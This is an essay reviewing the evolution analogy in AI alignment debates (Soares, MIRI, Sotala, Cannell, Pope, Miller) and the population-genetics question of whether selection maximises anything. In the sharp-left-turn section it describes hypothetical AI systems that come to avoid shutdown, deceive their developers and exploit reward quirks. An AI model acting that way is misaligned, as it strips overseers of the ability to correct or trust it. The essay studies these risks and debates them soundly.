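Soares complains that people conflate two claims when they argue about the evolution analogy. The weaker claim is that humans do not literally maximise inclusive fitness and regularly trade it against other things. The stronger is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included human good only in the way that human values include fitness.

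To support the modest claim, Soares asks how you would respond to two offers. In the first, someone would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does the same job for your fitness, but better, and would adjust your attractiveness so that you lose no potential partners. In the second, they would kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A real fitness maximiser would accept both immediately, but Soares expects that you would find the second abhorrent. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have found any such change already.

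More ordinary behaviour also supports the modest claim. MIRI's *A lot of people want kids* points out that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay to donate. Few tyrants used their power to have thousands of children. The page also cites falling birth rates, although these alone don't settle how well people's behaviour still serves their reproductive success.

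One reply is that people do care about children, often a great deal, so perhaps an AI could care about us in the same partial way and that would be enough. MIRI answers with a thought experiment. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, made the child immune to every illness and left their personality unchanged. MIRI expects that nearly all parents would want it once it was cheap and had a good safety record, even though their children would then carry none of their genes.

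MIRI expects that an AI with a humanlike amount of friendliness would eventually find its own version of this treatment. It would satisfy whatever its friendliness consisted of, but people would see only a pointless imitation of what they had meant. If it liked the signs of human contentment, for example, it might produce smiling things that were not people. Soares adds that small differences between two goals matter more the harder someone pursues one of them, because the best outcomes for each tend to be extreme, and the goals disagree most at the extremes.

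The DNA example depends on what we take selection's target to be. The treated children are a total failure if the target is copies of genes, but a success if it is surviving descendants. Soares accepts that it makes no sense to ask which one natural selection "wanted". He doesn't find this comforting, because an AI might look at people's muddled wishes and decide that they don't amount to clear goals either.

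The stronger claim also depends on how powerful the AI is. People have to deal with other people to get what they want, and an AI surrounded by other intelligent agents might likewise need to be honest and fair. That pressure might make it kind, as similar pressures may have done for humans. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human kindness comes from, but he leaves his argument for later. Without that argument, the stronger claim is convincing mainly for an AI that nobody can oppose. Even then, it doesn't follow that everyone would die. MIRI considers an AI that cares about us slightly and keeps a few people on a small preserve while it spends the rest of the universe on something pointless. MIRI expects a far worse outcome, but would reject the preserve as a plan anyway.

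### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI will at some point start to work well far outside the conditions of its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not carry over with its abilities. He calls this the sharp left turn. The AI would not have to redesign itself first, just as humans outstripped chimpanzees without understanding or rewriting their own brains. If the AI's abilities and good behaviour improved together, developers could instead correct small gaps as they appeared.

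He again uses human evolution as his model. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have worked out how either related to inclusive fitness. Humans can work this out, and they were intelligent enough to reach the moon even though they had never been selected for skill at rocket engineering. But they didn't replace hunger with calculations about fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

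Soares explains the difference by arguing that an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of task, just as arithmetic gives the same answers for apples and for coins. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into once they get close enough. He sees no similar well drawing an AI's aims towards those of its developers, because the same reasoning can serve almost any aim. Good reasoning can even undo earlier training. For example, an AI that had learned to accept being switched off might work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving nearly anything it wanted.

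He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AI follows goals that the staff describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from video games, refrains from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI still judges situations accurately, but it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful.

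This prediction is hard to test before it matters. Soares says that an AI's correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. The simulated mouse that ran to an empty corner is a small example of ability carrying over to a new setting without the intended goal, though that outcome was not inevitable.

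Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that humans pulled ahead for reasons peculiar to evolution, in which each generation dies and loses what it learned. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities. He traces part of the disagreement to how autonomous or supervised each side imagines the AI to be, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters because natural selection could not respond within a generation when people started using contraception, whereas developers can retrain a misbehaving model much faster if they notice the problem and the model cannot stop them.

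### Why a mother's love does not reassure them

Yudkowsky and Soares already include parental love in their argument, although its strength and persistence make it look like the best reply to them. MIRI lists love, family and children among the proxies that people care about in place of their genes. Suppose an accident leaves a two-year-old unable to have children later in life. Judged by reproductive success alone, the mother would often do better to put her effort into another child, but most mothers would go on caring for the injured child.

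On this view, our admiration for a mother's love for her child misleads us. We judge that love by human values, which evolution also produced, and then credit evolution with a good result. A species that had evolved to eat its young would presumably approve of that result too.

A defender of the parental model can accept all of this and reply that the mother's service to her child is what the model was meant to capture. Her love survives an injury that makes it useless for reproduction, and on MIRI's own prediction it would also survive the replacement of her child's DNA. That is the kind of lasting care Hinton hopes for. But selection favoured reproductive success, and love was one of the results. Developers who aim for love might likewise get a proxy for it. An AI trained on a simulated child, for example, could learn to exploit quirks in the simulation that produce a high score, and do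 nothing that would help a real child.

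## The case that human evolution gives no such warning

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as training that went wrong. Kaj Sotala, Jacob Cannell, Quintin Pope and Geoffrey Miller interpret that history differently, and they disagree with one another. Cannell thinks evolution aligned humans very successfully, whereas Pope thinks it failed almost completely, but for reasons that don't apply to AI.

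### Whether selection had a target to miss

Sotala's reply is titled *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, with the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He says it is technically incorrect shorthand to claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. He thinks it is at least misleading to add that humans then failed to pursue fitness.

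An example from a commenter who disagrees with Sotala helps to explain the distinction. In a cold place, animals with long fur leave more offspring, so long fur spreads. If the climate warms, short fur spreads instead. A biologist can use the difference in fitness to measure how strongly selection favours one coat over the other. On Sotala's view, selection favoured long fur and later short fur, but it did not favour a separate thing called fitness throughout.

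Selection can also reverse direction repeatedly. In the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala gives the example of bacteria, where selection sometimes favours those that make a toxin and its antidote, and sometimes those that make neither. He compares this to rewarding the Go-playing program AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again. The real AlphaGo had one consistent goal throughout its training, and he thinks humans never did.

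Some of the academic literature supports him. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be read as a measure of how intense selection is. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But the question is not settled. Jeler reports in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* that philosophers have used both kinds of definition for decades.

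If selection favoured particular drives, the question is whether people still have them, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. An ancient warrior might despise modern office life, but we can still see what attracted him to valour and power, and we enjoy both in sport and fiction. He could also understand some of what we do, such as working to eradicate a disease, if you described the people doing it as magicians. Sotala therefore takes evolution as weak evidence that an AI trained on human values would keep pursuing them.

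Another commenter replies that natural selection is still a fair analogy for inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. The commenter agrees that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but says that nothing important depends on it. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, more or less specify the behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people with the same old drives did unprecedented things: they learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international bodies and got rid of smallpox. An AI with similarly abstract drives could also start to act very differently without any change in those drives.

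Sotala answers that we would generally be happy with an AI that extended its drives in this way. But the warrior would approve of ending smallpox because he hated disease as we do. We would be happy for an AI to keep its drives only if training had given it the right ones. Otherwise it would keep the wrong ones, as the barn-painting AI would keep its secret liking for bright colours.

The commenter with the fur example makes a related point that is probably the best answer to Sotala. Selection could equally be said to have favoured "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" all along, because selecting for one trait also selects for every trait that matches it under current conditions. Developers who reward human values will likewise get whatever most simply matches those values on the training data, so Sotala's optimism doesn't follow even if he is right about the biology.

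In the end he accepts that an AI's behaviour might drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but he denies that human history shows it would change catastrophically by default. His critic replies that the milder claim is enough for the argument. That seems too quick, because drift of an unknown size justifies caution but doesn't show that disaster is likely.

It may also be a mistake to ask whether evolved traits in general carry over to new conditions, because some may and others may not. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, writes that natural selection can produce either a narrow solution or a general one. An animal might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general. Human drives could be just as mixed, since sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness without supplying calories, while a mother can still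 love a child who turns out to be infertile.

### Success by head count

Cannell accepts that evolution had something like a target and argues that humans hit it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success roughly by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He thinks Soares judges evolution's design by one detail, contraception, when only the score matters. Human reproduction depends on many overlapping drives, and any of them can fail in many people without harming the species. If these drives failed too often, the genes of people who consciously want many descendants would become more common.

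Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found traces of those species, such as the ruins of cities built by early elephants, but they have found none. They would also have found none if our kind of intelligence were so rare that humans were the only case. Cannell notes that if species had often failed in this way, people would probably not be here to discuss it.

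His main critic, who writes as TekhneMakre, thinks he is using the wrong measure. Selection promotes genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's size. Suppose animals average 2 offspring each, and carriers of gene A have 0.1 more than non-carriers, but A gradually lowers everyone's average by 0.5 as it spreads. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so A takes over. By then animals average only 1.6 offspring each, and the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

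Cannell answers that a gene like A can fail in the long run if it is too successful, and that selection also acts between groups and species. TekhneMakre replies that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that a gene's share of the gene pool is the relevant measure for sexually reproducing species in particular, which would favour TekhneMakre in the human case. By that measure, a large population is not evidence of success, because the shares add up to one whatever the population's size.

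Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell said that many individuals in most species never reproduce, and that selection works by trying many variants and losing most of them, so we should judge the species and not its members. TekhneMakre thought it mattered why an individual fails, and distinguished an animal that starves before it can mate from a man who could easily donate sperm but has no interest in doing so. Cannell pointed out that some men have gone to great lengths to donate, and that a few have even committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted these as real examples of people pursuing fitness but thought there were very few of them.

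TekhneMakre also argued that the high score was a by-product of people developing technology for their own reasons. For now, the power it gives them leads to more copies of their DNA. To find out what they want, we should look at what they do once they no longer need that power for something else. TekhneMakre hopes that people will one day stop depending on DNA. Cannell had said something similar in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He was about to have a child, but he hoped that people would eventually do more than be fruitful and multiply for ever. A critic immediately called this hope an example of misalignment.

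Cannell refused to count anything that had not yet happened, since it is circular to support one prediction of failure with another. He is right about that, although people's current desires are evidence about people today. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, a reply to Cannell, grants that evolved drives were good enough to produce billions of people in modern conditions. It raises the question of whether those drives work only while life stays similar enough to that of our ancestors.

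By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call people misaligned with natural selection, because natural selection has no wishes about the long-term future. TekhneMakre proposed the word "selection-misaligned" for an agent that a powerful process selects for one thing but that tries to achieve another. The warning about AI still applies, because developers do have wishes about the future and rely on a selection process to build the system that is supposed to serve them.

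Cannell says that humans succeed on any reasonable measure, so the exact choice of measure doesn't matter. Another commenter replies that it could matter later. Evolution so far is equally consistent with a process that favours copies in literal DNA and one that favours copies in anything that does DNA's job. If people one day replaced their DNA with something else, they would score zero on the first measure and highly on the second.

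Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems. In a large population, individual oddities tend to cancel out, so the group can serve a target well even if hardly any of its members do. He says the comparison would fail if a single AI suddenly took over the world, which would be like one medieval person gaining magical power over everything. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, which he admits leaves a high risk of doom. Even many AIs might not help much if they were copies of one model, because their shared faults would not cancel out.

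### What culture added to human learning

Pope's reply, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, concerns Soares's sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. Pope looks at why human abilities took off suddenly by evolutionary standards.

In most species, what animals learn dies with them, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates how much faster this is by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. These are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands to change the conclusion.

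So brains had been learning quickly all along, and the take-off came when people found a way to pass on what they had learned. Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on a comparable scale. They put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and then making one slight change to the design. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing all the earlier work would bring a far smaller jump than culture brought to humans.

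He compares evolution to a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to worry about their fuel tanks, but they can learn nothing about fuel tanks from EVO-Inc.

Pope makes a similar argument about contraception. Soares treats ancestral life as the training and modern life as the new conditions. Pope objects that people learn all their lives, so a modern person is not an ancient one who has moved somewhere new. Pope sees the two as separate training runs, like copies of a model that developers trained on different data. Their different behavior is unsurprising and tells us little about how one trained model would behave in new conditions.

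This doesn't make the example irrelevant, though, because people still inherit the system that makes sugar and sex rewarding, which selection shaped in a world without sucralose or condoms. Developers could have the same problem if they designed a reward signal for one set of conditions and kept using it in another.

Pope doesn't rule out a sudden leap in AI, which he thinks could happen if AI systems sped up AI research or gathered their own training data, for example by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects either leap to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study beforehand, and he expects alignment methods to keep working afterwards. As evidence, he lists eight methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, and he expects no catastrophic clash between any of them. But people made those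 advances and could check the alignment methods after each one, so this is weak evidence about advances that an AI might make quickly on its own.

In his 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes emphasizes supervision, which helps to show where Pope's argument applies. The argument works well for a model that learns from data its developers chose. A system that set its own problems, judged its own answers and built on them for years would be more like a human society with culture, and the human example would become more relevant again. Byrnes does not think natural selection is the closest comparison for AI.

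### Copying the way genes steer brains

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, suggests that alignment researchers could study animals as a working example of alignment. He compares the relationship between genes and brains to the future one between people and superintelligent machines. Genes are slow and perceive nothing, yet for about 540 million years animals with brains have generally behaved in ways that spread their genes.

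Genes do this partly by building reward systems. The environment doesn't label anything as a success, so inborn circuits have to score what happens to the animal, and it learns to get more of whatever scores well. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991. Each creature had an action network, which chose its behaviour, and an evaluation network, which provided the scores it learned from. The creatures inherited the evaluation network and could not change it by learning. At first most evaluation networks rewarded stupid behaviour, and a creature could learn to run straight at a predator. After many generations of selection, the surviving networks rewarded useful things such as finding food.

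Miller thinks animals need many separate rewards because one general reward for reproductive success would come too late. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they can't learn from results how to choose a mate. A single reward would also be easier for other animals to exploit and for the animal itself to cheat. He recommends dividing alignment into separate problems in the same way. Developers might look to immune systems for ways to protect an AI from hackers, and to food-sharing among primates for ways to make it share electricity and computing power. For a household robot that looks after children, they could study how people other than parents help raise children.

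One reader objected that an animal with many rewards still has to do one thing at a time. A gazelle that is hungry and afraid of a lion must either eat or run, so something in its brain has to weigh hunger against fear. An AI with many separate rewards would also have to weigh them against each other, and it could do so badly.

Miller himself raises a more serious difficulty. We see the animals whose rewards worked, but quadrillions of others died because theirs did not, and he thinks this should make us very cautious about aligning AI on the first few attempts. The same reader replied that natural selection solves every problem, easy or hard, by trial and error, so the deaths don't show that an engineer would find this one hard. That is a fair reply to Miller's pessimism, but it doesn't make the design a good model for developers. Trial and error found good reward systems when any one failure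 killed only a few animals, whereas developers of a superintelligent system might not survive their first failure.

### What each reply denies

Sotala disputes the biology because he thinks evolution set no single target for humans to miss. He also partly denies that humans are misaligned with evolution, since people have kept most of the drives that selection did favour. Cannell denies the misalignment outright. Miller mostly agrees with Cannell about the animals that survived, but counts those that died as failures and draws a more cautious lesson. Pope accepts that humans are misaligned, and even calls the gap between human values and inclusive fitness near-total, but denies that this supports the same conclusion about AI.

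The four replies are hard to accept together. If Sotala is right that selection had no target, Cannell's score doesn't measure success at reaching one. If Pope is right that we can learn nothing about AI training from evolution, neither Cannell's success story nor Soares's warning is relevant. Pope's reply has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how biologists settle their arguments about fitness. But even if he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares still have their separate argument about machines.

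## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Soares and Cannell both argue as if natural selection had a target, and Sotala says it had none. Biologists were arguing about a similar question long before anyone applied it to AI. Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that selection maximises fitness. They might work out how a bird would divide its day between feeding and watching for hawks if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, then compare the result with how real birds behave. Most population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, thinks both fields have reason to worry, because the ecologists may have built whole research programmes on a false premise, but if the geneticists are right, it is less clear why living things are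 so well adapted.

Three claims about natural selection are easy to confuse: that it has a direction, that it has a fixed target, and that it has a purpose. Selection has a direction at a given moment if some variants are becoming more common because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring, as long-furred animals may do in a cold winter. It has a fixed target if it keeps pushing some quantity, called a maximand, upwards until that quantity stops rising. It has a purpose if it wants something. A river has a direction at every point and keeps losing height until it reaches the sea, but it doesn't want to get there.

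### Climbing to a peak

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as a point on a map of hilly country. Its gene frequencies determine its position, and its height is the mean fitness of its members. In this picture, selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Birch points out that the picture combines the claim that selection moves populations uphill with the claim that they come to rest only on peaks. The first could be true without the second, because a population could climb reliably and still stop before reaching a peak.

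Both claims hold in a simple model where fitness depends on one gene, the animals mate at random and differ only in how well they survive, and the fitness of each genotype (an individual's combination of gene variants) does not depend on how common the others are. Sickle-cell anaemia is the usual example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, but people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0 with two. Selection then raises mean fitness to its maximum of 0.909, where about 9% of all copies of the gene are the sickle-cell variant. About 83% of newborns still have no protection and just under 1% have the disease, because two parents with one copy each can have children with none, one or two. So even when selection maximises mean fitness, most individuals can have less than the highest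 possible fitness.

The model can fail when fitness depends on several genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up the parents' combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it alongside different ones. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. But Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, note that it is difficult to construct a case in which gene frequencies cycle forever. They also cite proofs that populations settle down if selection is weak or if the genes contribute almost separately to fitness.

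### When selection lowers the average

Selection can lower mean fitness even without sexual reproduction. Suppose a large population contains two inherited types, cooperators and defectors. Individuals meet in random pairs and produce young of their own type in proportion to their payoffs. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

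If 90% of the population are cooperators, a cooperator scores $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$ on average and a defector scores $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$. The population average is $0.9 \times 2.7 + 0.1 \times 4.6 = 2.89$. Defectors have more offspring, so they make up about 16% of the next generation. Everyone then meets defectors more often, and the average score falls to about 2.82. After five generations, only 31% are cooperators and the average is 1.84. After eight, less than 1% are cooperators and the average is 1.02.

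The decline never reverses. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, defectors are ahead by $1 + x$, which is positive whatever the mix. The average is $1 + 3x - x^2$, which falls whenever $x$ falls. The population ends up with nothing but defectors and an average of 1, the lowest that any mix could produce. The same thing happens if the population changes continuously instead of in separate generations. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* gives the standard formula for that case, the replicator equation:

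$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\left(u_i - \bar u\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of type $i$, $u_i$ is its payoff and $\bar u$ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average, even if its spread lowers the average, as with the gene in TekhneMakre's reply to Cannell.

This is an example of frequency dependence, in which the success of a trait depends on how common it and its rivals are. Birch reports that more than 50 years of work on such cases has shown that mean fitness does not reliably rise and is rarely at a maximum when the population settles. Sometimes the population never settles because, as in rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of one rival and then loses to another, without any lasting improvement. Sotala's bacteria, which gain from making a toxin at some times and lose from it at others, may be an example.

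Although the average is at its lowest when everyone defects, no single animal could do better by changing, because a lone cooperator among defectors would score 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it helps to explain why ecologists and geneticists disagree. The ecologist asks whether each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do, and it is, but the geneticist asks about the population as a whole, which could do better.

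### What Price's equation and Fisher's theorem tell us

In 1970 George Price published an equation that gives the direction of change from one generation to the next. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of a gene variant in individual $i$, so that an animal with one copy out of two has $p_i = 0.5$. Let $w_i$ be its number of offspring. Price's equation is

$$\Delta \bar p = \frac{1}{\bar w}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, p_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i)\right].$$

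The left side is the change in the variant's average frequency. The covariance measures how far individuals with more of the variant also have more offspring, and it is negative if they have fewer. In the last term, $\Delta p_i$ is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and the average of these differences gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Dividing by the average number of offspring, $\bar w$, turns the result into a change in frequency.

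In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $p_i$ be 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator. The covariance is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (4.6 - 2.7) = 0.171$. Dividing by 2.89 gives 0.059, which is the rise in defectors from 10% to 15.9%. The last term is zero because the young are always the same type as their parent.

Price's equation holds for any population because it is only a way of accounting for change, so it can't show that selection has a fixed target. The covariance between fur length and fitness may be positive this century and negative in the next if the climate warms.

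In 1930 Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, stated his fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the rate at which mean fitness increases equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. The additive variance is the part of the variation in fitness that we can predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. A gene's average effect is roughly how much fitness would change if we gave a random individual one more copy of it. Since a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seemed to imply that mean fitness could never fall. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

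But Fisher himself later constructed a case in which mean fitness falls. In 1972 Price explained how both could be right. Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if every gene kept the average effect it started with. In a version for separate generations, Birch writes this part as

$$\Delta_F \bar W = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive variance and $\bar W$ is mean fitness at the start.

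In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mean fitness falls even though Fisher's theorem holds. The variance in fitness is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.9^2 = 0.325$, and all of it is additive because each type breeds true. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a rise of 0.112. Mean fitness would rise by this amount if defectors became more common while cooperators still scored 2.7 and defectors 4.6. But both types score less when there are fewer cooperators to meet, which lowers mean fitness by 0.187, so overall it falls by about 0.075.

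Biologists disagree about whether the part that Fisher isolated is the change due to natural selection. Birch says it isn't, because selection made defectors more common and so caused the lower scores that the theorem leaves out. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested calling it the change due to selection in a constant environment. This requires counting the other genes in the population as part of a gene's environment, along with the climate and the food supply. Birch answers that when genes affect one another's success, selection can't act without changing this environment, so no actual population of this kind meets the condition. We already knew that selection raises mean fitness when genes don't affect one another's success.

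The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens gives the theorem a more modest role. We can calculate the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes without knowing who mates with whom, which we would need to know to calculate the total change. This makes the theorem useful, but it describes the direction of selection at each moment, not a target that selection gets closer to.

### Harmful genes, mutation and chance

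Some genes spread even though their carriers have fewer offspring. An animal with two different variants of a gene normally puts each of them into half of its eggs or sperm, but a few variants get into more than half. Biologists call this meiotic drive, and the variants that do it are one kind of selfish genetic element. Suppose such a variant gets into 90% of a male's sperm but reduces his offspring from ten to eight. About seven of the eight inherit it, while an ordinary variant in an unaffected male would reach five of ten. The harmful variant therefore spreads while it is rare. In Price's equation, the covariance is negative because carriers have fewer offspring, but the positive last term outweighs it.

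Mutation also changes what offspring inherit, usually without helping them. Even if every member of a population had the best genotype, copying errors would soon produce worse ones, so mean fitness would settle below the maximum. For one family of models, *Mutation-Selection Balance* derives a different quantity that is maximised instead, which is fitness minus a loss from mutation. When mutation and selection balance, mean fitness equals the highest value this quantity can reach. This equality is exact only in special cases, such as when mutations all go in one direction.

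Genetic drift, or change by chance, can also work against selection. If only two animals carry a useful new gene and both die in a flood, the gene disappears. A harmful gene can become universal by luck. Such accidents matter most in small populations, where a few deaths can greatly change how common a gene is.

### Quantities that do rise

Some biologists have included drift and mutation in the quantity that evolution maximises, rather than treating them as interference. Iwasa introduced this quantity, free fitness, in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988). Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, used the same idea to describe the balance between selection and drift. They borrowed the mathematics from physics, where a gas at a given temperature balances low energy against disorder. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application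 of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, explain that a large population corresponds to a low temperature because chance disturbs a large population less.

In Sella and Hirsh's theory, mutations are so rare that nearly all members of the population have the same genotype most of the time. Occasionally a new genotype appears and replaces the old one. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of finding the population with genotype $x$, and let $P_0(x)$ be what that probability would eventually be if there were no selection. Let $f(x)$ be the logarithm of the genotype's fitness, and let $\beta$ be a number that grows with population size. We can then write free fitness as

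$$\mathcal F = \beta \sum_x P(x) f(x) \;-\; \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is larger when the population is more likely to have a fit genotype. The second measures how far selection has moved the probabilities from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. Free fitness is highest when $P(x)$ is proportional to $P_0(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$, and the process settles at that distribution.

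Suppose there is one best genotype and 1,000 others that are each half a per cent less fit, and that without selection they would all be equally likely. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives $\beta$ as twice the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals. With 500 breeders, the population has the best genotype only about 13% of the time, because it can drift into so many slightly worse ones. With 1,000 breeders, that rises to about 96%. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) says that evolution at such an equilibrium maximises free fitness rather than fitness.

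A single population can still become less fit. Sella and Hirsh found that once the process has settled, harmful replacements are as common as beneficial ones. The quantity that rises steadily is a property of the probabilities, which describe many populations or one population watched for a very long time.

The result also assumes that the product of population size and mutation rate is much smaller than one, as *Population genetics of translational robustness* explains, and that mutations are reversible. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) states that free fitness increases steadily only if each genotype's fitness stays the same over time and the process has an equilibrium. The result therefore doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which fitness changes with the mix of types.

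Iwasa's result covers a wider range of models. His method works for any random process whose next step depends only on its present state, as long as the process has a steady state in which every possible state has some probability. He first gives each state a suitable score, which often has a clear biological meaning, such as the logarithm of mean fitness, but need not. Because the method is so general, a rising free fitness is weak evidence that a population is adapting. Even without selection, free fitness would rise as drift and mutation spread the probabilities out.

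Another candidate comes from computer science. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) showed that when selection is weak and animals reproduce sexually, the standard equations for gene frequencies match those of a known learning method, the multiplicative weights update algorithm. Someone using this method to choose between advisers would give each one a weight and multiply it every day by a number that depended on how good that day's advice was. Better advisers would gradually gain influence, but the others would still have some.

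In evolution, the variants of a gene take the place of the advisers. A variant's frequency grows according to its average fitness alongside the variants of other genes. In a two-gene example from Meir and Parkes, one variant of gene A has fitness 1.5 alongside the first variant of gene B and 1.2 alongside the second. If 40% of the population have the first variant of gene B and 60% have the second, the gene A variant's average fitness is $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 1.2 = 1.32$. The average for the whole population is 1.005, so in one generation the variant's share grows from 25% to $25\% \times 1.32 / 1.005$, or about 33%.

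Chastain and colleagues concluded that each gene maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and diversity. For a gene whose variants started out equally common, the mathematics of the method gives this trade-off as roughly

$$\sum_i x_i U_i - \frac{1}{s}\sum_i x_i \ln x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the frequency of variant $i$, $U_i$ is the sum of its performance so far and $s$ is the strength of selection. The second part, the entropy, is largest when all variants are equally common. They suggested that this might help to explain why species keep so much genetic variety. An earlier version, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), argued that many variants could survive even at equilibrium.

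The formula gives this suggestion limited support. With two variants, the sum in the second part can never contribute more than about 0.69, but a variant that keeps doing better keeps increasing its lead. In the long run, performance outweighs the sum unless the variants' averages become equal. The title of *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) contradicts the suggestion.

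Chastain and colleagues also assumed that the variants of different genes stay statistically independent, so that knowing which variant of gene A an animal has reveals nothing about its variant of gene B. Meir and Parkes show that this conflicts with the equations, because selection itself makes the variants dependent. They prove that the match with the learning method holds without this assumption, and without weak selection, but they think the maximand means less than it seems to, because any population that settles down will maximise it, whether the equilibrium is good or bad. *Game changing mutation* adds that the original paper doesn't show that the population settles down or that its fitness keeps rising. The match with a powerful algorithm is still interesting, but Barton, Novak and Paixão say in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science* that whether it explains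 the success of natural selection or that of the algorithm depends on your perspective.

### Organisms that behave as if they were maximising

Ecologists mostly need animals to behave as if they were maximising something; they don't need a quantity that rises for the whole population. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has spent years trying to prove that selection leads to such behaviour. He borrows from economics the idea of choosing the best option from a set. The options are phenotypes, meaning features or behaviours that an animal could have. In his first version, the quantity maximised is the animal's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

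He connects this to genetics through two conditions. There is scope for selection if some heritable trait, real or hypothetical, would become more or less common in the next generation. There is potential for selection if some feasible phenotype would spread if it appeared. In 2002 he proved four links:

- If every individual does the best it can, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
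- If every individual falls short by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the maximand.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is doing the best it can.

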